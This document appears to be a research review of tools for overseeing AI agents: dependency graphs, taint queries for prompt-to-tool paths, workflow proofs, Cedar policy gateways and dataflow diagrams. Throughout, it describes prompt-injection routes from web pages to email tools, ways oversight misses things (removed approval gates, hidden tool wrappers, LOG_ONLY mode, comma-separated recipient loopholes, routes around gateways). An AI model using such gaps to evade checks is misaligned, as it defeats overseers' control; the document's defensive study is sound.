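The other query looks for prompt-to-tool risks. It is a form of taint analysis, which tracks whether untrusted input can reach a sensitive operation. It returns every combination of a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive capability *c* for which

- *p* can reach *a* through data-flow edges,
- *a* can reach *c* through control-flow edges, and
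- *a* itself supplies arguments to *c*.

Suppose SendEmail is the only sensitive capability. ResearchAgent's prompt reaches ResearchAgent directly and OpsAgent through the handoff, and OpsAgent's prompt reaches OpsAgent. Both agents can reach SendEmail through control flow, ResearchAgent by way of OpsAgent. But only OpsAgent fills in the email's arguments, so the query returns two results:

1. ResearchAgent's prompt, OpsAgent, SendEmail
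2. OpsAgent's prompt, OpsAgent, SendEmail

The result that starts from ResearchAgent's prompt is more useful because it crosses from one agent to the other, and a reviewer who read only OpsAgent's definition would miss it. Adding the session's edges to and from OpsAgent would not change either result.

Whoever runs the query must choose which prompts count as sources and which capabilities count as sensitive. Both choices strongly affect the results, because almost every agent has a prompt. A web search also sends its search terms to an outside server, so a cautious reviewer might count WebSearch as sensitive and get at least one more result. The query starts only from prompts, but an attacker in this example would more likely plant instructions on a web page. The graph contains that route, from WebSearch to ResearchAgent to OpsAgent to SendEmail, but a reviewer would have to start the search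 at WebSearch to find it.

### Removing the approval gate

The developer removes the gate by changing `require_approval` from `"always"` to `"never"`. Deleting the setting would leave the gate in place because, according to OpenAI's guide to MCP tools, the API requests approval by default before it shares data with a remote server. An analyser therefore has to account for each framework's defaults, or it will wrongly report a missing gate wherever a developer has left the setting out.

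When the setting is `"never"`, the graph loses the ApprovalPolicy node and its component edge, and the path from OpsAgent to SendEmail shortens from two steps to one. Both queries still return the same results, because the bill-of-materials query omits control policies and the risk query accepts any control-flow path from the agent to the capability, whether or not it passes through a gate. An overseer could therefore detect the gate's removal by comparing the two graphs, but not by comparing the two risk reports.

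The repair is easy because the graph already contains the gate. If the program deletes approval nodes before it looks for control-flow paths, as in the office assistant's test for unattended actions, the risk query returns nothing when the agent has the gate and both results when it doesn't. The program should delete only the nodes that make a person approve the action, because control policies also include automatic guardrails and validation checks, which an injected instruction may get past.

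Approval can also apply to only some of a server's tools. OpenAI lets developers list the tools on an MCP server that may skip approval, so an agent might need a person's consent to send an email but not to delete one, even though both tools are on the same server. AgentFlow's example represents the whole server as one node, and a single gate on that node could not show which tools need approval.

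Other researchers have used similar graphs for different purposes, including checking whether a workflow provably obeys a written rule. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for feedback loops in which an agent could repeat a costly or state-changing action with no effective limit. The example has no loop between its agents, but would have one if OpsAgent could hand work back to ResearchAgent.

### What AgentFlow found on GitHub

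AgentFlow reported at least one prompt-to-tool path in 238 of the 5,399 projects (4.4%), and 4,357 paths in total. Paths led to tools that send something outside in 129 projects, access files in 74, query databases in 42, and run commands or code in 41. Some projects are in more than one group. The published query does not account for approval gates, so these figures do not show how many of the projects would act without approval.

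The rate was about 14% for projects using the OpenAI Agents SDK, 3.5% for LangChain and LangGraph, and 1% for CrewAI. These figures don't show that CrewAI is the safest, because AgentFlow recognises less than a third as many constructs for CrewAI as for OpenAI's SDK and may find fewer of the paths that exist.

The median analysis took 14 seconds, although one project in 20 took more than two and a half minutes on a large server. At that speed, a supplier could regenerate the graph for every release and compare it with the declared bill of materials. The comparison would be a reflexion model for agents, in which a gate listed in the bill but missing from the code is marked as an absence.

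### Comparison with other generators

Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow's graphs with those of two open-source tools that work mainly from a program's syntax tree, a structured outline of its code. Repello's *Agent Wiz* has parsers for ten frameworks and generates a threat report from the extracted workflow. *Agentic Radar* covers five frameworks, including the workflow tool n8n, which AgentFlow does not support.

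On 60 projects built with three frameworks that all three tools support, Agent Wiz finished every project, AgentFlow finished 59 and Agentic Radar failed on 29. AgentFlow recovered 314 capabilities, against 54 for Agentic Radar and 35 for Agent Wiz. It was also the only tool to recover any data-flow edges (1,222) or control policies (60). An overseer could not have used either of the other tools to compute which actions untrusted text can reach or to check for an approval gate.

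The evaluation compared AgentFlow's bills of materials with those from three other generators, made by Cisco, Drako and Trusera. It used 100 projects, 20 from each of AgentFlow's five frameworks.

| Generator | Projects finished | Components | Agents among them | Bindings between agents and other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 2,295 | 784 | 1,008 |
| Cisco | 100 | 141 | 17 | 22 |
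| Drako | 100 | 971 | 141 | None |
| Trusera | 100 | 3,615 | None | None |

Trusera's bills were the longest, but they listed mostly models, packages and similar entries. Drako found agents, prompts and tools, but none of the 107 relationships the paper counts in its output linked an agent to its tools, model, prompt or memory. A reader of such a bill for the two-agent example might learn that the program contains two agents and an email tool, but not which agent can send email.

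Of Cisco's 22 relationships, 20 connected an agent to its model. The tool was meant to do more, since the documentation for Cisco's *AI BOM* says it also infers links from agents to tools and memory. The comparison is also somewhat dated, because by October 2026 the tool used 23 scanners to find candidate components and required a language model to confirm or reject each one. That may well find more, but a language model can judge the same code differently on different days, and an overseer who compares bills of materials from two dates needs to know that a new entry reflects a change in the product.

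These totals count everything a tool produced, whether or not it was correct. Two authors checked AgentFlow's graphs and bills of materials against the source code, but the paper gives no error rate for the bindings. The totals also depend on how the researchers counted. AgentFlow recovered 599 prompts from the 60 projects in the graph comparison but 434 from the 100 projects in the bill-of-materials comparison, even though the 100 include those 60.

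The bills also have gaps. AgentFlow found 565 capabilities but only 403 bindings between an agent and a capability, so at least 162 capabilities, more than a quarter, have no agent attached. Some may be tools that a developer wrote but never used, which would be harmless. Others may belong to an agent through a connection that AgentFlow missed, in which case the bill understates what that agent can do. Readers cannot distinguish these cases using the bill alone.

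### Where the errors came from

To test the risk reports, two of the authors read the source code behind 100 of them and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path from prompt to tool was real, but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators that AgentFlow had misclassified as general code execution. The graph therefore had the correct path in 98 of the 100 reports, and nearly all the errors came from the list of sensitive tools.

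Whether all 25 should count as false alarms depends on what the overseer is worried about. A file reader such as the office assistant's `search_files` cannot delete anything, but an agent that can also send messages could use it to leak files. A company worried about leaks would want the file readers reported, and could safely leave out the calculators.

An approval gate is not among the reasons given for those 25. Either hardly any of the sampled tools had one, or the reviewers counted a path as a vulnerability even if a person had to approve the action. A company that relies on gates would need to know which is true before treating 73% as AgentFlow's precision.

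The AgentFlow paper also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found nine with a risk that AgentFlow had missed. Custom wrappers caused several of these misses. A developer might write a function called `do_action` that takes the word "send" or "delete" as an argument and runs the matching command. The registry has no entry for that function because nothing in the framework's vocabulary marks it as dangerous. Other misses came from programs that attach tools while running or coordinate their agents with custom code, and from LangGraph-specific ways of binding tools.

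The 100 sampled agents were all ones that AgentFlow had not flagged, so finding missed risks in nine of them does not mean that AgentFlow finds 91% of risks. The total number missed depends on how many unflagged agents there are. If the corpus had 5,000, a 9% rate would mean around 450 agents with a missed risk. A report of no risks is therefore weaker evidence than a report that finds one. The custom wrappers are a particular worry because a developer could write one to hide a tool from the analyser.

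### Possible paths and actual behaviour

An agent dependency graph contains every connection the program's structure permits. In the two-agent example, AgentFlow cannot determine whether ResearchAgent will search the web or hand over to OpsAgent, or whether OpsAgent will send anything, because each action depends on the model's output at runtime. The developer can also make a handoff conditional. OpenAI's SDK accepts a function that enables or disables a handoff at runtime, so a handoff shown in the graph may be available only to some users.

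An analysis of an agent's authority should include every permitted connection, because an overseer wants to know about the email tool before anyone misuses it. But the resulting report will be full of paths that may never cause harm. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives some idea of how many. Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, starts from each sensitive operation in the code, such as running a command or writing a file, and collects evidence of what could influence it and what might block it. It found 23,866 such operations in 67 repositories. It found evidence that something like a tool's input could influence 41% of them, and it found a possible guard, such as a list of allowed commands or a login check, for 13%.

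Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was still awaiting a decision. The other 20 worked as the code suggested, but protections or limits on their use kept them from being vulnerabilities. The 22 were not a random sample, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere. Still, this result is a good reason not to assume that all 238 of AgentFlow's projects are exploitable. Wang and colleagues confirmed their sampled reports by reading code, without attempting any attacks, and they suggest using the graph to choose which paths to test dynamically.

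*AgentLens* (November 2026) makes a similar criticism of another static analyser, Agent Audit. It reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, and argues that a flaw found in the code may be impossible to trigger in an actual run.

Cui also tested how much information is lost when a graph leaves out guards. Five of the nine held-out cases had a guard. The full graph showed all five, while a simplified graph with only the operation and its effect showed none, because it had no place to record them. The test is not evidence about AgentFlow, which records control policies, but it does illustrate that a reviewer who receives only a list of dangerous operations cannot tell which ones are guarded. AgentFlow's risk query has the same weakness, even though the underlying graph does not.

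### Credentials and servers outside the code

Even a perfect analysis of the code by AgentFlow would leave other gaps, because the code doesn't contain the whole deployed system. Credentials are the clearest example. OpenAI's *MCP connections* guide tells developers to supply them for each session or store them in a separate vault, and to keep secrets out of reusable agent definitions. This is sound security practice, but it means two companies can run identical code with very different authority. One company's email credential might let the agent send only from a shared address, while the other's lets it send from any employee's account. Cui's analyser records only privileges that are explicit in the source code, and it found none for any of the 23,866 operations.

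In OpenAI's older built-in connector for Gmail, every tool only reads data, but the tools that search and read messages need a credential with the permission `gmail.modify`. The permission's name can mislead an overseer about what the tools do, and an overseer who inferred the credential's power from the list of tools would underestimate it.

Remote servers are the other large gap. In the two-agent example, `send_email` is only the developer's label for a server at a web address. OpenAI's API requests the list of tools from that server while the program runs, and the list might include tools for reading the mailbox or creating forwarding rules. AgentFlow's graph would still have one node called SendEmail. The server's code may also not match its tool descriptions, and its operator can change both without editing the program that AgentFlow analysed.

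Some of the missing information is in deployment files. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes the analyser that AgentLens criticises. This analyser reads deployment files as well as Python code, and looks for exposed credentials and MCP settings that grant too much access. Since most MCP applications keep their server list in a configuration file, reading these files should recover connections that a search of the code alone would miss, but only if the analyst has the files from the live deployment. AgentFlow's tests used the latest public version of each project, which may differ from what anyone was running.

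For remote tools, developers can narrow the gap with the `allowed_tools` setting in OpenAI's API, which limits which of a server's tools the agent can use. If the two-agent program allowed only a tool for sending mail, the agent couldn't use a forwarding tool that the server later added under another name. The API also returns a list of the tools it imported. An overseer who kept those lists could fill in the SendEmail node with the tools the server actually offered, and see when the list changed.

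## Agentproof and Cedar: proving that a system obeys a written rule

A company that lets an agent pay invoices will probably have a rule such as "no payment before approval". Test runs can reveal that the agent breaks the rule, but even a hundred clean runs don't prove that it never will. A program can instead search a description of the system for a counterexample, meaning a path or request that breaks the rule. If the search covers every possibility in the description and finds none, this proves that the rule holds for the description. Whether it also holds for the running system depends on how well the description matches that system.

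### Agentproof's six checks

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, March 2026) presents a tool that runs such searches on workflows built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. Agentproof mainly reads the workflow object that the framework builds from source code, whereas AgentFlow reads the source code itself. Each node in the resulting graph is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a human review or a router that chooses what happens next. An edge means that one step can directly follow another. The graph therefore records the order in which steps can run, but not credentials or data flows.

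Agentproof makes six structural checks:

| Check | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | The entry leads to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | Every step the workflow can reach leads on to an exit |
| Dead ends | Every step except an exit has a next step |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a router has the label "conditional" |
| Human gate | The graph contains a human step |
| Tool declaration | Every tool step names its tools |

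Most of these checks catch workflows that are broken rather than dangerous. In the paper's example, the developer of an email agent forgot to connect the drafting step to the sending step, so ordinary emails silently stop at the draft. When a check fails, Agentproof returns a witness path that shows the problem. Here the path runs from the start through the classifier, the router and the handler for normal mail to the stuck draft.

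The human-gate check matters most for an agent's authority, but a single human step anywhere in the graph satisfies it. In Agentproof's optional, stricter version, the user lists the sensitive tools, and every path from the entry to one of them must pass through a human step.

### No payment before approval

Suppose a workflow has four nodes, with `review` as a human step:

`start` → `review` → `pay` → `end`

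The stricter check tests the rule by deleting `review` and its edges, then searching from `start`. The search can't reach `pay`, so every path to a payment goes through the review.

If a developer adds an edge from `start` to `pay` so that small invoices go through faster, the search still reaches `pay` after `review` is deleted, and Agentproof returns `start` → `pay` as the counterexample. But the new graph passes all six standard checks, including the human gate, because it still has a review step. An overseer who receives a clean report therefore needs to know which version of the check produced it.

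Even the stricter check proves less than the rule seems to require. It proves that a review comes before the first payment, but the graph doesn't record the outcome of the review. If `review` leads to `pay` whatever the reviewer decides, the company will pay rejected invoices and the check will still pass. And if the developer lets `pay` repeat so that the agent can pay in instalments, the check requires a review only before the first instalment.

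### Rules about order in time

For rules about sequences of events, Agentproof has a small language with seven forms:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G !a` | *a* never happens |
| `a -> F b` | After *a*, *b* must happen before *a* happens again |
| `a U b` | *a* holds at every step until *b* happens |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | *b* must follow *a* within *k* steps |
| `a -> F b -> F c` | After *a*, *b* and then *c* must happen before *a* happens again |
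| `(A) AND (B)` | Both rules hold |
| `(A) OR (B)` | At least one rule holds |

The language can't directly express "no payment before approval". The natural way to write it is "not *pay* until *review*", but the grammar allows "not" only in the first form, so the example above used the stricter human-gate check.

The language can handle the instalments, though, with the rule `pay -> F review`. Agentproof turns this into an automaton, a small machine with three states. It starts out idle, and a payment switches it to waiting. A review switches it back to idle, but a second payment while it is waiting counts as a violation. Agentproof then explores the graph and the automaton together, visiting every reachable combination of node and state, of which there can be at most 12 here. If `pay` can repeat, it finds this path:

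`start` (idle) → `review` (idle) → `pay` (waiting) → `pay` (violation)

If a workflow passes both this rule and the stricter human-gate check, there is a review before every payment.

People can easily write the wrong rule in this language. One of the paper's examples, labelled "Deploy approval", is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. This requires approval after a deployment and before the next one, so an agent could deploy first and seek approval later. Under the automaton in the paper's proofs, the agent could deploy once and never seek approval, because only a second deployment counts as a violation. A correct proof that a workflow obeys this rule would therefore not guarantee approval before deployment.

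### How well Agentproof was tested

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each and deliberately included common mistakes. Agentproof found structural defects in five of them (28%), including dead ends in two. Ten (56%) had no human step. Because the team planted the defects, these shares measure what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are in real products.

The figure for missing human steps is also less certain than it looks. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 for that check, with one false positive, which implies only three clear true positives. The other six cases were "arguable", meaning that a low-risk task might not need a human. The test also checked only whether a human step was present, so it would have passed a workflow in which the agent could bypass that step.

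The team also wrote 15 policies in areas such as privacy and software deployment, and all of them fit the seven forms. This is weak evidence that the language is sufficient, because the same people designed it and were unlikely to propose rules it couldn't express, as they acknowledge. A comparison with simulated runs is more persuasive. The researchers generated ten random runs of each workflow, and the exhaustive search found an email draft with no review after it, a violation that all the random runs had missed.

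The structural checks are fast enough for a developer to run on every change. They took 0.04 milliseconds on a graph of 50 nodes, 4 milliseconds on 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds on 5,000.

The extraction is the weakest part. Agentproof recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but these were simple stand-ins for real programs. In LangGraph workflows, it recognises a human step by looking for "human" in the name. A step called `manager_approval` would not count, which would cause a false alarm. More worryingly, a step called `humanize_text`, in which a model rewrites a draft, might count as an approval gate. The planned fix is to look instead for the markers that make LangGraph pause and wait for input.

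Agentproof is also less useful for agents like the office assistant, whose model can call any tool at any time. Its workflow graph would be little more than a loop in which any tool can follow any other, so nearly every rule about order would have a counterexample. Even in more structured workflows, some counterexamples may be impossible in practice, because the search ignores the conditions on a router's edges. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

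### Zelkova: access policies as logic

Another way to control an agent is to check each action as the agent attempts it. Cloud providers already do this for ordinary users and programs with access policies, which state who may do what to which resource. These policies are enforced descriptions, because the system consults them on every request. Policies can be long and hard to read, so Amazon Web Services (AWS) built a tool called Zelkova to analyse them.

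Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain how Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A request gets through if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. Their example has two policies for the files of a university course:

- **Policy X** lets students read `Exam.pdf`, and lets teaching assistants read `Exam.pdf` and `Answer.pdf`.
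- **Policy Y** lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read `Answer.pdf`.

For a request by person *p* to read file *r*, the formulas are roughly:

- *X* = (*p* = student ∧ *r* = Exam) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = Exam ∨ *r* = Answer))
- *Y* = (*r* is in the course folder) ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = Answer)

Zelkova passes such formulas to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. To check whether Y allows anything that X forbids, Zelkova has the solver search for a request that satisfies *Y* ∧ ¬*X*. One solution is a teaching assistant reading `ClassRoster.pdf`, and another is a stranger reading `Answer.pdf`. For *X* ∧ ¬*Y*, the solver proves that no such request exists, so Y allows everything that X does and more. Y lets everyone except students read the answers, which is easy to miss because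 the policy explicitly denies students access.

An overseer can use the same comparison to check a rule. The overseer writes the rule as a policy that allows every request the rule permits, and the solver looks for a request that the real policy allows but this one doesn't. At the time of the paper, Zelkova solved 99% of queries in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS services called it many millions of times a day.

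The answer depends on how someone defines the question. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of Zelkova's tests for whether a policy is "public" is whether it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. A policy just below the threshold would not count as public under that test, although many computers might still have access.

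*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk, presents a simplified version of Zelkova that the speakers built independently from the published paper, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on anything secret. But the talk also argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for cloud policies. This may be right for a short policy that an engineer can read in a minute, but the guarantees matter more when dozens of policies interact or when a language model writes them.

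### Cedar and agent tool calls

Zelkova had to handle a policy language that AWS customers already used, whose wildcards make some questions very hard to answer. AWS later designed a new language, Cedar, with analysis in mind. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the language leaves out features such as general loops so that a solver can always decide the formulas produced from its policies. Encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Cedar denies every request that no policy permits, and a matching `forbid` always overrides a `permit`.

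The researchers proved important properties of Cedar using a mathematical model of the language. A separate program makes the decisions, and they ran large numbers of random tests to check that it behaves like the model. This is unusually good evidence for a security product, although the match between the program and the model was tested rather than proved.

Companies can now apply Cedar to agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature on 3 March for AgentCore, the company's service for running agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call, including the arguments, before passing it on. Because the rules are outside the agent, a prompt injection can't talk the gateway out of them. A rule for the office assistant might look like this, with the gateway's name shortened:

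```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail__send_message",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.recipient like "*@example.com"
};
```

If this is the only rule for `send_message`, the gateway blocks any message to a competitor's address, whatever the model has read. The agent would need separate permits for `read_mail` and `search_files`.

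AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of what the analysis can catch. A policy allows discounts on bulk orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new version gives the discount to an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked, even though the extra condition makes the policy look stricter. Cedar's analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive.

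This is very useful for monitoring what agents become able to do. The comparison covers every possible request, so an overseer can tell whether an edit has expanded an agent's permissions without guessing from the changed lines. However, it covers only changes to the policy, so it does not detect when a tool starts doing something new under the same name.

AgentCore users can also describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. The solver then checks for signs of a bad translation, such as a rule that allows everything or one with impossible conditions, but it can't check whether a plausible rule is the one the user wanted. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the policy's condition is `amount < 500`, which rules out a refund of exactly $500. This mistake makes the rule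 slightly too strict, but the solver would just as readily accept one that made it too loose.

There is little independent evidence about AgentCore policies. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod has published hands-on trials, including Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, which used a policy that allows only refunds below 200. Another trial, *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, added a content filter that scores each request from 0 to 1, and the policy compares that score to a threshold. The solver can analyze the threshold but can't determine whether the filter's score is right. These trials help check the documentation, but they don't measure how often companies write overly broad policies.

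### How an enforced policy can still fail

An extracted graph is a copy of the workflow, so it goes out of date when a developer edits the workflow or when the program changes its own steps while running. Agentproof's proof would then apply only to the old version. A Cedar policy can't go out of date this way because the gateway uses the policy itself to make each decision, but the policy can still fail to do what an overseer expects.

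A policy might not be enforced, because AgentCore has a `LOG_ONLY` setting that records what a policy would have done without blocking anything. Developers can use it to test a rule on real traffic, and can apply it to one policy or to the gateway's whole set. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the gateway-level setting takes precedence, so a policy can have the mode `ACTIVE` and still block nothing. An overseer therefore needs to see the gateway's configuration as well as the policy. The same page has a sample command that creates a policy with the option `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, so an overseer can't assume that every policy in use has passed the solver's checks.

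An error can also stop a rule from being enforced. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, for example by referring to missing information. If that policy is a `forbid`, Cedar does not enforce the prohibition for that request. Cedar's validator is meant to find such errors in advance, which is a good reason to use it.

Other policies work as written but are too broad. The office assistant's rule accepts any recipient that ends in `@example.com`. If the mail tool accepts several addresses separated by commas, an injected instruction could put an outsider first and a colleague last, and the message would go to both. A solver would find this loophole immediately, but only if someone thought to ask whether the rule permits a recipient containing a comma.

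The agent may also have a route around the gateway, such as a browser with access to the employee's webmail, and the gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. An overseer would find this route in a graph of the whole system, not in the policy. It therefore makes sense to use the graph to check that every route to a sensitive action goes through the gateway, and Cedar to check what the gateway lets through.

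Finally, an agent can do harm with an action that the policy rightly allows. The office assistant could send the salary file to a colleague who shouldn't have it, because the policy allows sending to addresses inside the company. The arguments an agent passes to a tool may also be false. In the AWS discount example, the customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model. Cedar can require a quantity of at least 50, but it can't check whether the customer ordered that many, so the discount tool has to check the actual order.

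### Enforcing an order of events

AgentCore can't easily enforce "no payment before approval" because each decision depends only on the current request and the information attached to it, and the gateway doesn't track earlier approvals. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes interceptors, which are pieces of a developer's own code that run before the Cedar check and can add information to the request. To enforce this rule, an interceptor could look up whether a manager has approved this particular invoice for this amount, and the policy could permit the payment only if one has.

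This would be a stronger control than the review step in the four-node graph, which doesn't distinguish approval from rejection or one invoice from another. But the guarantee would depend on the lookup code, which the Cedar solver doesn't analyse. If the code returned "approved" whenever the database was down, the policy would let every payment through during an outage.

A newer product, AWS Greenlight, combines order-based rules with enforcement. AWS released a preview on 1 December 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that Greenlight's solver searches every order in which an agent could call its tools, and that a rule can depend on what has happened earlier in the task. Greenlight also checks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, like those of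 the office assistant.

According to Wheatley, AWS says that companies need to test each rule only once, because the proof covers every situation. The limits that Dickson found in the product's documentation suggest that this is too optimistic. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The analysis also covers only the gateway that the customer specifies, and doesn't establish that the agent has no access to another one. A company could therefore prove its payment rule with Greenlight and still pay an unapproved invoice, either because the approval tool made a mistake or because the agent reached the payment system by another route.

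## Dataflow diagrams: whether they help analysts and who keeps them current

People still mostly do the work of noticing that an agent might reach the payment system by a second route, and security analysts often use a dataflow diagram to do it. The diagram shows processes, data stores and outside parties such as users, with arrows for the data moving between them. The office assistant's graph is a dataflow diagram with call and permission edges added.

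Many security methods start from a dataflow diagram. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) report what they believe was the first experiment to test whether having such a diagram makes an analyst more accurate. The experiment used microservice applications (programs split into small services that communicate over a network), not AI agents.

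### An experiment with 24 students

The participants were master's students in a software security course at Hamburg University of Technology. On average they had 1.1 years of work experience as developers and little practice in reading Java. Each student analysed two open-source Java applications in lab sessions a week apart. They had the source code and a short written description for both applications. For one, they also had a dataflow diagram with security labels and links from its items to the lines of code that proved the items existed. One group had the diagram in the first week and the other in the second, so practice did not favour either condition.

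The students answered six questions, and their average scores were as follows:

| Question | Maximum | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port number of the gateway | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Library that implements the gateway | 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Outgoing connections of one service | 2 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Whether those connections are encrypted | 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Whether all business services check authorisation | 2 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
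| Which service handles authorisation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Total | 9 | 4.79 | 6.75 |

The total was 41% higher with the diagram, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). The students were no faster, taking 35 minutes with the diagram and 34 without.

The question about outgoing connections showed the largest gain and the only one that was statistically significant on its own. In one application, the code created the service's three connections in different ways, through a direct call, a registration with a service registry and a registration with a tracing server. A student had to know the Java frameworks to recognise all three in the code, but the diagram showed them as three arrows. Agent frameworks hide connections in a similar way, so this is probably the result that matters most for agents.

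The correct answer to the encryption question was "no" for every connection, so the students had to notice that something was missing, as an overseer must when an agent has no approval gate. They did better with the diagram, even though it had no symbol for a missing feature and they had to infer from the lack of an encryption label that a connection was unencrypted. That inference is risky, since a label may be missing because whoever made the diagram never checked. Schneider and colleagues consider this the hardest open problem with such diagrams.

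### Links from the diagram to the code

The students also had to point to code that supported each answer. The diagram and its links did not help with this overall: evidence scores averaged 2.71 out of 9 with them and 3.08 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

The paper does report that students who used the links in at least four of the six tasks scored 315% higher on evidence than students who used them less. But students chose whether to use the links, so the frequent users may simply have been more careful. The links also served as the answer key for evidence, so a student who copied the right link was almost certain to score, although the researchers checked other evidence by hand. The links seem useful to people who follow them, but providing them was not enough.

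Most students trusted the diagram without separately checking the code. They reported using the diagram for 88 answers and the source code for 55, but 34 of those 55 involved neither the diagram nor the links. So at most 21 answers combined the diagram with the source code, and at least 67 used the diagram without it. For some of those answers, students will have followed a link instead.

The students seldom checked the diagrams, but this did no harm in the experiment because the diagrams were correct. The researchers had used them to prepare the reference answers. Nobody received a diagram with a missing connection, so the study does not show how analysts cope when a diagram no longer matches the system. Judging by how seldom these students checked, many would have repeated such an error.

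The sample was small, the two applications had very similar designs, and experienced analysts might gain less from a diagram than novices did. Because an agent's model chooses its tools at runtime, an analyst would have to judge which of the possible paths matter even with a correct diagram.

### Reviews of AI systems

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people review AI agents more accurately when given an architecture description. The evidence on AI models as reviewers is mixed.

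The closest test is in *EAIR* (2026), a study of the risks that arise when agents in a company interact. An AI auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol examined records of 100 multi-agent runs under three conditions: with an annotated graph of the interactions, with a graph showing only the connections, and with no graph. In all three conditions, it found the problems that the researchers had planted. The auditor queried the connections-only graph 567 times but did not need it to find them. In every condition it also had the raw records and the company's documents, which probably contained most of the same information.

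By contrast, the AI auditor in *AgentLens* confirmed fewer vulnerabilities in a coding agent when researchers removed the architecture graph. In *Formal Architecture Descriptors as Navigation Primitives for AI Coding Agents*, Jin (2026) found that architecture documents, whatever the format, reduced the steps a coding model needed to locate the right code by 33–44%. However, Jin's 24 tasks involved finding code, not judging whether a system was safe.

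A description may help reviewers who would otherwise have to search for the relevant information, but add little for those who can already read all of it. That would fit all of these results. A regulator looking at a large company's agents would usually have to search. But this explanation is a guess based on very different studies, and only an experiment with real overseers could test it.

### What recovery tools miss

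Few companies will pay an analyst to redraw every diagram after every release, so the practical alternative is to recover the diagrams from code, as AgentFlow does for agent programs. *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2024) tested nine recovery tools on 17 open-source Java applications. It compared the results with diagrams drawn and verified by hand, which contained 385 connections.

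Eight of the nine tools were supposed to find connections. Three found none, and two found fewer than ten. The other three differed greatly in usefulness, as measured by precision (the share of reported connections that are real) and recall (the share of real connections that are reported). In a system with 50 connections, a tool should find about 50 × recall. The number of false connections it reports is the number of real connections found × (1/precision − 1).

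| Tool | Precision | Recall | Found, of 50 | Missed | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | 0.92 | 0.83 | 42 | 8 | 4 |
| MicroDepGraph | 0.98 | 0.51 | 25 | 25 | Fewer than 1 |
| Attack Graph Generator | 0.39 | 0.86 | 43 | 7 | 67 |

Code2DFD's diagram would give an analyst a good overview but is less reliable for tracing paths. A three-connection path appears in the diagram only if the tool finds all three connections. If misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.83³, or about 57%. An overseer who used the diagram to compute what untrusted text can reach would therefore miss about 43% of such paths.

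Accepting every connection that either Code2DFD or Attack Graph Generator reports would find about 48 of the 50 real connections, but also more than 50 false ones. Accepting only the connections that both report would remove the false ones but leave just 36 real ones. Since a person can rule out a false connection but can't investigate a missing one, an overseer looking for a hidden route might accept the longer list.

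These figures may overstate Code2DFD's performance, because the lead author's group built both the tool and the dataset. The applications had only 5 to 17 components each and mostly used the same Java framework, so larger or more varied systems could be harder. Reading only the deployment files would have missed 65 of the 182 components.

A diagram that matches the code can still differ from how the program behaves when it runs. *CATMA* (Cao, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) compared the diagrams of four of these applications with traffic recorded while they were running. The method resembles a reflexion model, except that it checks the code against the deployment. Across the four applications, 54 components or connections appeared only in the diagrams and six appeared only in the traffic.

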